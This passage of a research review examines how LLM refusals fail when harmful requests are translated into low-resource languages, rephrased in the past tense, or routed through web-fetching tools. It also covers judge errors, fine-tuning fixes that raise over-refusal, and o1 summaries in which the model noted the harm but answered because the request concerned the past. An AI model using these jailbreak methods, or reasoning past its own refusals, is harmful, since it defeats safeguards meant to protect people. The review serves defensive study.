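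The language of a request was a very poor predictor of whether the reply would be safe. In held-out data, the average rate for each language ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one 53 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The full formula did so 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent without τ, the request-specific gap, so τ adds information. Language and type of harm together explained only about 8 percent of the variation in τ, so most of it is specific to individual requests.

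The gaps were still most common in the languages with the least text. In Javanese, 44 percent of the requests were harder than in English by more than the language's general difficulty would predict, compared with 34 percent in Swahili and 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons had larger gaps than requests about discrimination. In low-resource languages, models also more often refused a request on one try and gave a harmful answer on another, so testing each request only once is least reliable in those languages.

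Translation quality explained about 1 percent of the variation in τ, but it accounted for some of the most extreme values. In Bengali, a request about starting a car without its key became one about warming the car up. The request had one of the largest gaps in the data, and the judge counted 57 percent of the models' replies to it as unsafe, although explaining how to warm up a car is not a failure to refuse. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems, or 11 percent in total. Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97 percent when they checked their translations.

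Even an excellent translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers reviewed 30 requests with excellent translations but very large gaps, and identified a cultural or conceptual reason for 12 of them. Some of these mentioned things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening or more formal in the new language. The English originals also had a problem, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

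### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe language overall in Zhang and colleagues' data, although the accounts from 2023 predict that it should be the safest because safety training covers it best. For 22 of the 61 configurations, the attack success rate was higher in English than in any of the other nine languages, including the low-resource ones. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Each model appears at several settings of randomness, so the count by model, six of 16, is more informative.

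Across the Grok configurations, the attack success rate was 22.0 percent in English, 15.4 in Javanese, 14.7 in Swahili and 12.3 in Bengali. Most of this came from the models that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4 percent of the English requests and 18.8 percent of the Bengali ones. The versions that reason first had rates of 10.0 and 6.8 percent.

Poor comprehension could produce this pattern, because a model that cannot read Bengali also cannot help with a harmful request in it. Zhang and colleagues used another model to check Grok's replies in these four languages for signs that Grok had not understood the language. It found such signs in 2.2 percent of replies, and excluding those changed each rate by less than one point. The audit counted any reply that engaged with the request as understood, so a confused but relevant answer would have passed. But when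 they read 300 pairs of replies themselves, they found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which is hard to explain as confusion.

The reversal also appeared on a second benchmark, XSafety, whose makers had used Google Translate. English was the worst language for 22 of 53 configurations there, but compared with the first benchmark, eight GPT configurations had joined this group and eight Grok ones had left. The researchers describe the reversal as a trait of particular model families, but this change makes that doubtful, since it suggests that the choice of requests matters too.

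*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) gives independent evidence that the pattern reverses in at least one commercial model. It tested models on requests from HarmBench, another public test set, in ten languages. English was the safest language for the open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet.

No one has explained the reversal. Mismatched generalization concerns requests that a model refuses in English, and the Grok models that show the reversal most strongly answered about a third of the English requests. A model with weak refusals in English has little refusal behavior to carry over to other languages, so the reversal does not refute mismatched generalization. But mismatched generalization does not predict that such a model would refuse more often in Bengali, so it cannot be the only way in which language affects refusals.

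The Grok results also show how narrow a developer's own figures can be. Zhang and colleagues tested faster variants of Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 with different requests, so their results do not contradict the rate of at most 1 percent on xAI's Grok 4 card. But the card covers six widely spoken languages, where the problem was already small in 2023. OpenAI's 2025 tests did include low-resource languages, and a few requests translated into them still got past o3's refusals.

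Translation alone seems to have become a much weaker way around refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues' rate of 0.4 percent for two open models, over 60 languages, suggests this. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simple translation no longer gets past safeguards effectively, although low rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu partly reflected poor machine translation. In the longer tests in *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), where models used tools over several turns, other languages also did not consistently make harmful help more likely than English did.

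### When a model can fetch a web page

Models increasingly look things up before they answer, so they can refuse a harmful request either by declining to fetch a page or by fetching it and then declining to help. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, from October 2026, measures the two kinds of refusal separately. The researchers gave ten models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help with it. They translated the requests into six languages and kept the page, the system prompt and the tool description in English. Chinese and Hindi have a fair amount of text in mC4, a large multilingual collection of web text, while Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole have very little.

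The first measure is the admission rate, the share of requests for which the model called the tool. It averaged 46.9 percent in English and 67.4 percent in the other six languages, and every model's average was higher outside English. The second measure is the share of admitted requests that received a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o. The table gives both measures for three groups of models. Closed-weight models are those that people can use only through a company's service.

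| Models | Admitted: English | Chinese, Hindi | Four lower-resource languages | Harmful if admitted: English | Chinese, Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Four closed-weight models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

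Among admitted requests, harmful answers were more common in other languages than in English for the closed-weight models, and less common for the small ones. Qwen-3.5-27B accounted for most of the increase in the middle group. The figures for the small models are less complete than they appear in the table. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fetched a page for about 208 of the English requests but produced only 60 answers that the judge could score.

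The second measure can mislead if read without the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted 39.5 percent of the requests in English and all of them in Lao. It gave harmful answers to 73.5 percent of the admitted requests in English and 48.5 percent in Lao. The share of all 296 requests that ended in a harmful answer was still higher in Lao, at about 48 percent compared with about 29 percent in English. For the four closed-weight models together, this share was 17.7 percent in English and between 28.2 and 55.3 percent in the other languages.

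Admission might rise because models call tools more readily when they read an unfamiliar language. To check this, the researchers asked eight of the models, in five of the languages, for a harmless summary of the same pages. The closed-weight models fetched the page for about 95 percent of the harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their admission of harmful requests rose from 39.1 percent in English to 73.3 percent in Igbo. The gap between the two rates shrank from 56.5 to 22.0 points. For the small models it shrank from 35.5 to 1.4 points, so in Igbo they fetched pages for harmful requests almost as often as for harmless ones.

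The requests might also have changed in translation. Two GPT models accepted between 86.5 and 100 percent of the translations, depending on the language. A Gemini model with a stricter standard accepted only 74.0 percent of those in Igbo. Keeping only the 202 Igbo requests that all three judges accepted reduced the rise in admission from 27.5 to 23.3 points, so mistranslation explains at most a small part of the rise. The researchers also had a different model retranslate the Hindi and Igbo requests. For the closed-weight models, the increase in Igbo was still 29.7 points, but the increase in Hindi fell from 4.3 points to 1.0. The Igbo result looks solid, but the small Hindi increase depends on which model translated the requests. The researchers could not find suitable native speakers to check the requests, and a translation that three models accept may still sound odd to a reader of Igbo.

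Of the 296 requests, 80 asked for copyrighted text, and models admitted 88.2 percent of these in English, compared with about 32 percent of the other requests. The increase remained in all three groups of models when the copyright requests were left out, and the largest increases were for harassment and bullying. Another version of the test gave the closed-weight models no address and let them decide whether to search. They searched in response to 14.9 percent of the harmful requests in English and 23.9 to 57.9 percent in the other languages.

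These results seem to conflict with those in *Helpful to a Fault*, but the two studies mostly used different languages. *Helpful to a Fault*, the earlier study, covered Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. In Chinese and Hindi, the two languages they share, the closed-weight models' admission rate rose by less than 5 points on average. The large increases were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

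### What the small models' harmless answers were

The decline in harmful answers from the small models in lower-resource languages seems to have occurred mainly on requests they had not understood. When asked to summarize each request's goal in English, these models identified at most about half of the goals in those languages. The researchers matched these results to the models' answers, leaving out the copyright requests. On requests that the models had understood, the share of harmful answers was similar, at 67.9 percent in English and 71.0 percent in the lower-resource languages. On requests that they had not understood, it fell from 63.8 percent in English to 53.7 percent in the lower-resource languages.

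An automated audit sorted the answers that GPT-4o had marked as not harmful. When the request was in English, the page was in Chinese or Hindi, and the four small models had to answer in the page's language, 40.0 percent of these answers were real refusals. Another 51.5 percent were evasive or unusable, or 34.5 percent without the vague answers that may have been deliberate attempts to avoid helping. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9 percent were refusals.

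The same audit of translated requests gives a similar result. Among the small models' harmless answers, real refusals made up 70.1 percent in English, 60.8 in Chinese, 47.9 in Hindi and 23.3 in Lao. For the closed-weight models the share never fell below 65.6 percent, so their low rates of harmful answers mostly reflect real refusals. No human checked the audit's labels.

The language of the answer also affected how often the models gave harmful answers. Translating only the page did not consistently change this rate, and the models mostly kept answering in English. When the researchers required the closed-weight models to answer in the language of the page, harmful answers to the same requests rose from 50.3 to 57.4 percent. Nearly all of the increase was in Chinese and Hindi, and about half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to answer in English. The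 requests were always in English, so the language of the reply mattered even when the request was in the language that safety training covers best. This resembles the Base64 results from 2023, in which GPT-4 gave far more harmful answers when it also had to reply in Base64.

The judge can also score languages differently. The researchers translated a sample of answers to Igbo requests into English and had GPT-4o score both versions. It marked 46.6 percent as harmful in Igbo and 57.1 percent in English, although the translations may have caused some of the difference. Swahili showed a gap in the same direction. If the judge misses harm in languages it handles less well, the increases outside English are probably larger than the study reports. The same weakness in GPT-5.2 could explain part of the reversal in Zhang and colleagues' data. Their human check covered only 30 replies in each language,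 and the judge agreed with the raters less in Bengali than in English.

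## Requests in the past and future tense

Putting an English question into the past tense changes a word or two, and any chat model can still read it. When a model refuses a request in the present tense but answers it in the past tense, misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation, although it complicates the results for Zulu and ROT13. It is less clear that the two versions mean the same thing, because "How did people bake bread?" may be a question about history.

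### The 2024 experiment

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each request 20 times as a question in the past tense, and sent every version to the model under test. Both models generated text with some randomness, so the rewordings and the replies varied between tries. A request counted as answered if at least one of the 20 tries drew a harmful answer. The researchers then repeated the experiment in the future tense.

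Three judges scored the replies. GPT-4 rated each one from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for a reply that fully answered the harmful request. Llama-3 70B labeled each reply safe or unsafe, with instructions to label a reply unsafe only if it gave specific details. A keyword rule checked for stock refusal phrases.

The table gives attack success rates as judged by GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B. For direct requests, it lists only GPT-4's rates, which were within two points of Llama-3 70B's.

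| Model | Direct | Past (GPT-4) | Future (GPT-4) | Past (Llama-3 70B) | Future (Llama-3 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% | 12% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% | 47% |
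| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% | 42% |

Llama-3 8B, the most resistant model, was the only one run with a system prompt written to encourage refusals, so training alone does not explain its low attack success rates. R2D2 is a research model trained to withstand an automated attack that adds optimized strings of characters to a request. That training gave it little protection against changes of tense.

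GPT-4o was more vulnerable to past-tense requests than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Unlike the gap on Base64, this one can't come from a difference in reading ability, because both models read the past tense well. OpenAI had evidently fixed a previously known weakness in GPT-4o but not this one. Strings optimized against another model got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 47 percent of requests and from GPT-4o on 1 percent, as judged by Llama-3 70B.

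### Twenty tries

A model with an independent 10 percent chance of answering harmfully on each of 20 tries would reach an attack success rate of 88 percent.

GPT-4o reached its 88 percent differently, giving harmful answers to 57 percent of the requests on the first try and to another 31 percent over the next 19. If every request had a 57 percent chance of succeeding on each try, the total would pass 90 percent by the third. The requests must therefore have differed a great deal in how readily GPT-4o answered them, and it refused about 12 percent in all 20 wordings. Even the first-try rate, which better reflects what a user who asks once would get, is high.

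The 20-try rate is harder to interpret for other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53 percent could mean that every request had just under a 4 percent chance of success on each try, or that the model would answer 53 of the requests every time. Llama-3 8B's 27 percent could likewise come from a chance of less than 2 percent per try.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not state how many tries each direct request got. If each got 20, the comparison in the table is fair. If each got one, GPT-4o's 1 percent should be compared with its 57 percent on one try rather than its 88 percent on 20. Even then, the difference in tries could explain only a small part of the gap, because a 1 percent chance on each of 20 tries gives only an 18 percent chance of at least one success.

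### Three judges

The measured effect depends heavily on the judge. For GPT-4o in the past tense, GPT-4 found harmful answers to 88 percent of the requests, the keyword rule 73 percent and Llama-3 70B 65 percent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 53, 61 and 25 percent, respectively. Llama-3 70B was instructed to require specific details, so some of the answers that only GPT-4 counted as harmful were probably vague.

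Counting a request as a success if any of 20 tries succeeds also multiplies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies would flag at least one reply to 33 percent of the requests over 20 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Such mistakes are more likely with past-tense requests than with direct ones, because a general account of how some crime used to work is harder to recognize as harmless than a one-line refusal. The paper reports no hand-labelled sample, which would have shown how often the judge made them.

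The keyword rule also makes errors. It put GPT-4o mini's rate on direct requests at 34 percent, while both model judges put it at 1 percent.

By all three judges' ratings, every model gave harmful answers to more of the past-tense requests than of the direct ones. The ratings are less consistent for the future tense. With GPT-4 as judge, the past tense was more effective than the future tense on every model, but with Llama-3 70B or the keyword rule, the future tense was more effective on R2D2. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the two tenses were only six points apart on Gemma-2 9B, which could be chance with 100 requests.

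### What changes along with the tense

Rephrasing requests in the past tense worked almost every time, on most models, for requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It worked less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain more conspicuous words, and that detecting those words is often enough to trigger a refusal. They also noticed that the past tense tended to work for requests that called for general knowledge and to fail for very specific ones, such as a request for a poem about a particular event.

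The rewording may also have changed some requests more than others. If "Explain how to bake bread" becomes "How did people bake bread?", a good answer can still contain a recipe. But if "Write a limerick teasing my brother" becomes "How did people write limericks teasing their brothers?", a good answer may not contain a limerick. Users often want harassment and disinformation written for them, whereas they more often want hacking and fraud explained. A low attack success rate for harassment could therefore mean that the model recognized the harm or that the reworded question no longer requested harassing text.

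According to *Mood Matters* (2026), every request in JailbreakBench is originally a command. Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned these commands into questions, which changed the grammatical mood as well as the tense. The questions were also worded generally and often left out some detail.

The future-tense requests were also reworded, so comparing them with the past-tense ones helps separate the effect of tense from that of rewording. GPT-4o went from 1 percent on direct requests to 61 percent in the future tense, so much of its rise in the past tense may have come from rewording in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 5 percent in the future tense against 53 percent in the past, and for that model the past tense itself seems to matter a great deal. The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions under the caption for the future-tense ones, so readers cannot check there how GPT-3.5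 Turbo was told to write the future-tense versions.

Varying one grammatical feature at a time would separate these effects. *Mood Matters* used Llama-3.3 70B to write seven versions of each JailbreakBench request, differing in mood, tense and voice (active or passive), with samples checked by hand. It did the same for 100 harmless requests on related subjects, which the 2024 experiment left in their original form. The paper concludes in its subtitle that "syntactic sensitivity undermines safety alignment", attributing the weakness to sentence structure generally rather than to the past tense alone.

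### Models that reason first

OpenAI trained o1-mini and o1-preview, released in September 2024, to write out a chain of reasoning before answering and to reason about its usage policies. By the 2024 measure, this gave them little protection against past-tense requests. GPT-4 judged that rewording harmful requests in the past tense succeeded for 84 percent of them on o1-mini and 78 percent on o1-preview, about as high as on GPT-4o mini.

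Andriushchenko and Flammarion read the answers and found that many were of little use to someone with bad intentions, despite their scores. A model might give general advice on writing an article instead of writing it, or describe a process without the details needed to carry it out. GPT-4, the judge, probably scored some answers too high, since its instructions reserved the top rating for full answers. They concluded that o1's reasoning had made its answers less informative without making it refuse much more often, and called for finer measures of how useful a harmful answer is.

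The o1 models' low rates on direct requests (2 and 3 percent) are also hard to interpret, because they reflect both the models' own refusals and a separate filter that OpenAI ran in front of the models. On average, the filter blocked 78 percent of the present-tense requests and 27 percent of the past-tense ones, so it had the same weakness as the models.

According to the summaries of o1's reasoning, in successful attacks the model often noted that the request might be harmful, then observed that it concerned the past and answered it. In these cases the model recognized the possible harm but decided that the historical setting made an answer acceptable. Whether that decision is ever right depends on how harmful a historical answer is. The summaries condense the reasoning, though, and the evidence comes from a few published examples and the researchers' description of the rest.

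### Training a model to refuse in the past tense

If models fail because their safety training contained too few past-tense requests, adding more should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They reworded 50 of the 100 requests in the past tense, producing 394 versions, and paired each version with the same short refusal. They used the other 50 requests for testing.

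They mixed these refusals with ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything. They kept the number of refusals fixed and reduced the number of conversations from about 19,000 to about 900, which raised the share of refusals from 2 to 30 percent. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of refusals in the mix | Past-tense rate (GPT-4) | Past-tense rate (Llama-3 70B) | Over-refusal |
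|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

With refusals at 5 percent of the mix, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests in any of 20 tries, but it refused about one harmless request in five. The 2 percent mix was a better compromise, cutting the past-tense rate by two-thirds while raising over-refusal by three points. By comparison, Llama-3 8B had a similar past-tense rate of 27 percent but refused 19 percent of the harmless requests.

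These numbers are rough estimates. The first row must come from all 100 requests, including those the researchers later used for training, because 47 percent of 50 is not a whole number. Each of the other past-tense rates comes from 50 requests, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

In the experiment, refusals learned on 50 past-tense requests carried over to 50 others. But the harmless requests were not in the past tense, so the results don't show whether the model learned to recognize harm or to refuse any past-tense question that mentions a crime. A model that refused all such questions would refuse every harmful test request, but it would also turn away a history student who asks how smugglers brought tea into England in the eighteenth century. The experiment needed a control set of harmless past-tense questions on the same subjects.

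The fine-tuning examples paired refusals only with past-tense questions, yet the over-refusal column shows that the model also began refusing harmless requests in their original form. The model seems to have learned, in part, to refuse certain topics regardless of tense, which is cruder than intended.

### The same remedy on other models

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, ran a similar test on four open models from 2024. They used the same 100 requests with 20 past-tense rewordings each, and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. Before any further training, the past-tense rates were between 28 and 51 percent.

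For Gemma-2 9B, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report a past-tense attack success rate of 74 percent, while Park and colleagues report 38 percent. Both studies used the same model to reword the requests and gave the judge the same instructions, so most of the difference probably comes from using GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4 as the judge, although a different system prompt may have contributed.

Park and colleagues then repeated the 5 and 30 percent mixes and measured refusals on two general sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless but alarming-looking, neither rewritten in the past tense. The table gives the past-tense attack success rate and the refusal selectivity, which is calculated here from the refusal rates on those two sets.

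| Model | Past-tense rate: before | 5% mix | 30% mix | Selectivity: before | 5% mix | 30% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42% | 21% | 3% | 60 points | 43 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 47% | 0% | 67 points | 52 | 1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38% | 0% | 0% | 26 points | 10 | 4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 28% | 21% | 8% | 49 points | 37 | 8 |

The 5 percent mix that had worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo brought the rate of harmful answers to zero on only one of the four models, Gemma-2, and it cut that model's score on a standard test of general knowledge from 72.2 to 43.1 percent. The 30 percent mix nearly always stopped the harmful answers, but Qwen2.5's 0 percent rate is almost meaningless because the model also refused 98.5 percent of the harmless set.

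Selectivity fell on every model with both mixes. Training on past-tense refusals had made the models more likely to refuse overall and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Park and colleagues' own method adjusts a few components linked to past-tense failures and then fine-tunes the model. It lowered past-tense attack success rates to between 8 and 19 percent, but it also cut selectivity by roughly half. These results do not show how the fine-tuned models would treat a real history question, because Park and colleagues did not test harmless past-tense requests either. They also do not describe keeping the training requests separate from the test requests, so the lower attack success rates may overstate how well the methods work.

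### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment on the leading chat models of 2025 or 2026 using the same requests, number of tries and judges. The 88 percent figure describes GPT-4o in 2024, and there is no equivalent figure for its successors.

The closest test is *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which covers GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. As in 2024, models were less safe when requests were phrased in the past tense than in the future tense. The study compared direct requests in the present tense with historical and speculative versions. It also tested requests with several nested references to time, to find out whether complicated wording would distract a model from the harm.

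The way they changed the requests limits the comparison with the earlier work. Their example of a past-tense request puts a date before a present-tense question, as in "5 years ago how do people bake bread", and their future version names a date ten years ahead. These edits change the time frame more than the tense, and a model might respond to the date, the verb or the odd grammar.

Outside text, Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, reports that current image generators have a similar weakness.

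### Why tense might differ from language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the failure to past-tense requests being out-of-distribution for safety training, which makes it a case of mismatched generalization. They cite the success of their fine-tuning as support. But they also believed that refusals learned in English carry over well to other languages, so they had to explain why a change of language should matter less than a change of tense. They hypothesize that a model represents the same concept similarly across languages, so that training in English covers the others, while the past and present tenses need distinct representations. They did not examine any model's activations to test this.

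Refusals carry over fairly well to widely spoken languages, but less well to low-resource ones. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53 percent of requests in Zulu on a single try, close to GPT-4o's first-try rate of 57 percent for requests in the past tense. The models, requests and judges differed, so the match is partly luck, but it is hard to maintain that refusals generalize well across languages and poorly across tenses. The 2026 study of models that fetch web pages found that the gap for low-resource languages persists in newer models, in this case for Igbo.

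A weaker form of the hypothesis could still hold. Perhaps refusals carry over to the extent that a model represents two forms of a request alike, and Igbo shares less with English than French does. That would fit both sets of results, but it would not explain why tense in particular should be a problem. A model has to keep track of tense to answer correctly and of language to reply in the right one, but neither prevents it from representing the subject of the request the same way each time.

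Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two further reasons why the future tense works less well than the past. Safety training may contain more harmful requests in the future tense or about hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the past as more benign. The o1 summaries fit the second explanation, since they mention the possible harm but then treat the request as historical. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, because adding past-tense refusals would lower the attack success rate in either case. Counting the tenses in a model's safety examples would test the first explanation directly, but the examples used for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not public.

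## Why safety training carries over less than capability

A toy model, with invented numbers, illustrates how a refusal can work in one form and fail in another. Suppose that a model refuses a request whenever

aH + bF > 3.

H is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. F is 1 if safety training covered the form of the request and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights a and b. A real model's decision depends on far more than two features. The table compares two settings of the weights, the harm rule and the mixed rule, for a model whose safety training was all in English.

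| Request | H | F | Harm rule (a = 4, b = 0) | Mixed rule (a = 2, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English | 1 | 1 | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |
| Harmless, in English | 0 | 1 | 0, answers | 2, answers |
| Harmful, in Igbo | 1 | 0 | 4, refuses | 2, answers |
| Harmless, in Igbo | 0 | 0 | 0, answers | 0, answers |

Both rules fit the English data perfectly, as would any weights with b no higher than 3 and a + b above 3. F never varies in the training data, so more English examples would not determine how much of the score should come from harm and how much from form. One refused harmful request in Igbo would rule out the mixed rule, because the model can refuse it only if a is above 3.

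The mixed rule still separates harmful from harmless requests in Igbo, scoring them 2 and 0. This gap is as large as in English, but both scores fall below the threshold, so a model using the rule answers the harmful requests too. Researchers have looked in the activations of real models for this pattern, in which a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but still answers them.

H can also be a fraction. If a model reads Igbo badly and registers only half of the harm in a request, even the harm rule gives a score of 2, and the model answers. From the outside, this looks like the mixed rule's failure. Safety examples in Igbo would correct the mixed rule's weights, but a model that reads Igbo badly needs to learn more of the language first.

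### Narrow coverage

Wei and colleagues' explanation of mismatched generalization matches the gap in the toy model's training data. Safety training covers few forms of a request, so it doesn't determine how the model behaves on the others. Public safety datasets are narrow. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. Developers' private data may be broader, since Beam's training included disguised requests.

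Safety training can also cover too narrow a range of harms. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, argue that safety measures often overfit to harms common in Western-centric datasets. Translating such a dataset into Hindi would cover Hindi requests about Social Security numbers but miss harms that matter mainly in India. The researchers trained models in six languages on both global and local harms, with little loss in general performance.

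Safety tends to be weaker in languages with fewer resources, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review that includes tests on 12 Indic languages. Safety training that covers few languages would produce this pattern, but so would a model's poor comprehension of low-resource languages. A language with little safety data usually has little pretraining text too, so comparing languages cannot separate the two causes without experiments that change the training data.

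### Refusals learned as a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the developer wanted the model to learn. For example, the book-club assistant might learn to refuse any question containing the word "ending". It would then refuse a harmless question about which novel has the most admired ending, but would reveal an ending to a reader who asked in Portuguese.

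In the toy model, F could stand for an alarming English word instead of a familiar form. If nearly all the harmful training requests contain such a word and nearly all the harmless ones do not, the weights a = 0 and b = 4 fit almost as well as the harm rule. Unlike the mixed rule, this word rule refuses harmless English requests that contain an alarming word, and it gives harmful and harmless Igbo requests the same score of 0, because a model that follows it has learned nothing about harm that could carry over.

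The evidence that models learn shortcuts, such as refusing requests that contain alarming words, is indirect. This word rule fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that conspicuous words often trigger refusals of past-tense requests. It would also explain why models refuse harmless requests that look alarming. But a model relying only on English words should lose nearly all its refusals in Latvian or Polish, and the training experiments described below contradict that prediction. No study appears to have tested the explanation directly, for example by training one model on data in which alarming words predict harm and another on data in which they do not, then comparing their refusals in new languages.

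### Languages the model reads badly

The strongest evidence for a cause in pretraining comes from Shen and colleagues' comparison of the pretrained Llama 2 7B with its official chat version. Their harmful rate is the share of harmful answers among replies that engaged with the request. Before any safety training, this rate was about the same in the five high-resource languages (77.4 percent) and the five low-resource ones (80.4 percent). In the chat model it fell to 35.6 and 57.0 percent, so the gap grew from 3 points to about 21. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered.

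The chat model also learned to follow instructions better in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. The share of replies that engaged with the request rose from 33.0 to 90.8 percent in high-resource languages, but only from 24.8 to 36.8 percent in low-resource ones. Multiplying the averages gives a rough attack success rate of 32 percent in high-resource languages and 21 percent in low-resource ones, so the chat model looks safer in the languages where its refusals were weaker.

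These results fit Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the bottleneck lies in pretraining, but they don't rule out gaps in the safety data, since Meta's may have contained little Igbo or Hausa. Shen and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence, because they translated the same safety examples into every language and the rate of harmful responses still fell less in the low-resource languages. However, they used a 1.3-billion-parameter model for the translations, and it may have translated Kamba worse than French, which would make the low-resource examples less useful for training.

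Reinforcement learning is also weak in languages the reward model handles poorly, because the model can't reliably pick the better of two replies. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, put reward-model accuracy on low-resource languages at 49 to 50 percent, about chance. The figure comes from a diagram in their 2026 conference slides, which do not name the model or the languages or describe the test, so it is best treated as unverified.

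If chance accuracy were typical, reward models would usually give no push toward refusing. In 100 comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer, a reward model with 90 percent accuracy scores the refusal higher 90 times and the harmful answer higher 10 times, a net push of 80 toward refusing. At 50 percent accuracy the net push is zero, and at 49 percent it is slightly toward harm. Shen and colleagues' reinforcement learning barely changed the harmful rate in low-resource languages, as expected with a poor reward model. But their supervised training, which uses no reward model, also worked less well there than in high-resource languages, so poor rewards can be only part of the explanation.

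### Copying a safe teacher

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) propose that safe behavior is harder to generalize because it depends on the task in a more complicated way. They compared two students, one that learned by imitating a teacher that did tasks safely and one that imitated a teacher that did the same tasks while ignoring safety. They measured how much each student's actions differed from its teacher's on new tasks.

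Their theorem covers a simple control problem. The state of a system, such as the position and speed of a drone, is a list of numbers x, and the controller chooses an action u. The next state is

Ax + Bu + Dw,

where w is a disturbance, such as wind, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which determines how costly each deviation is, while a fixed matrix R sets the cost of acting. For each task there is a best controller K. The unsafe teacher uses the best controller for random disturbances that average out to zero. The safe teacher uses the one that does best against the worst disturbance of a limited total size.

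The Lipschitz constant, written Lip, is the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that caused it. If it is high, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, and practice on one is a poor guide to the other. Under their assumptions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [α³ ÷ (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch any vector, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how nearly A, B and R reach their extreme values in the same direction.

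The proof assumes that the system is stable by some margin, which caps ‖A‖ at a level that depends on B and R. It also assumes that A, B and D are symmetric and that all four fixed matrices commute (the order of multiplication does not matter), so that the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems. A and D must also both be nonzero in at least one of the directions that determine α.

The result does not always guarantee that safety is harder. Suppose α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1. The stability assumption then requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26, and the factor in brackets is 1 ÷ (6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the factor is 3.3, so the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. With ‖A‖ = 0.25, it is 0.67, so the theorem allows the safe controller to be less sensitive. Slutzky and colleagues found that the safe controller was more sensitive in every simulation, even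 when they violated the assumptions.

They also ran experiments with a simulated quadcopter and with a language model that handled customer records in a text-based web browser. In the browser experiment, Llama-3.2-1B imitated GPT-5.2, whose prompt included safety requirements when it acted as the safe teacher but not when it acted as the unsafe one.

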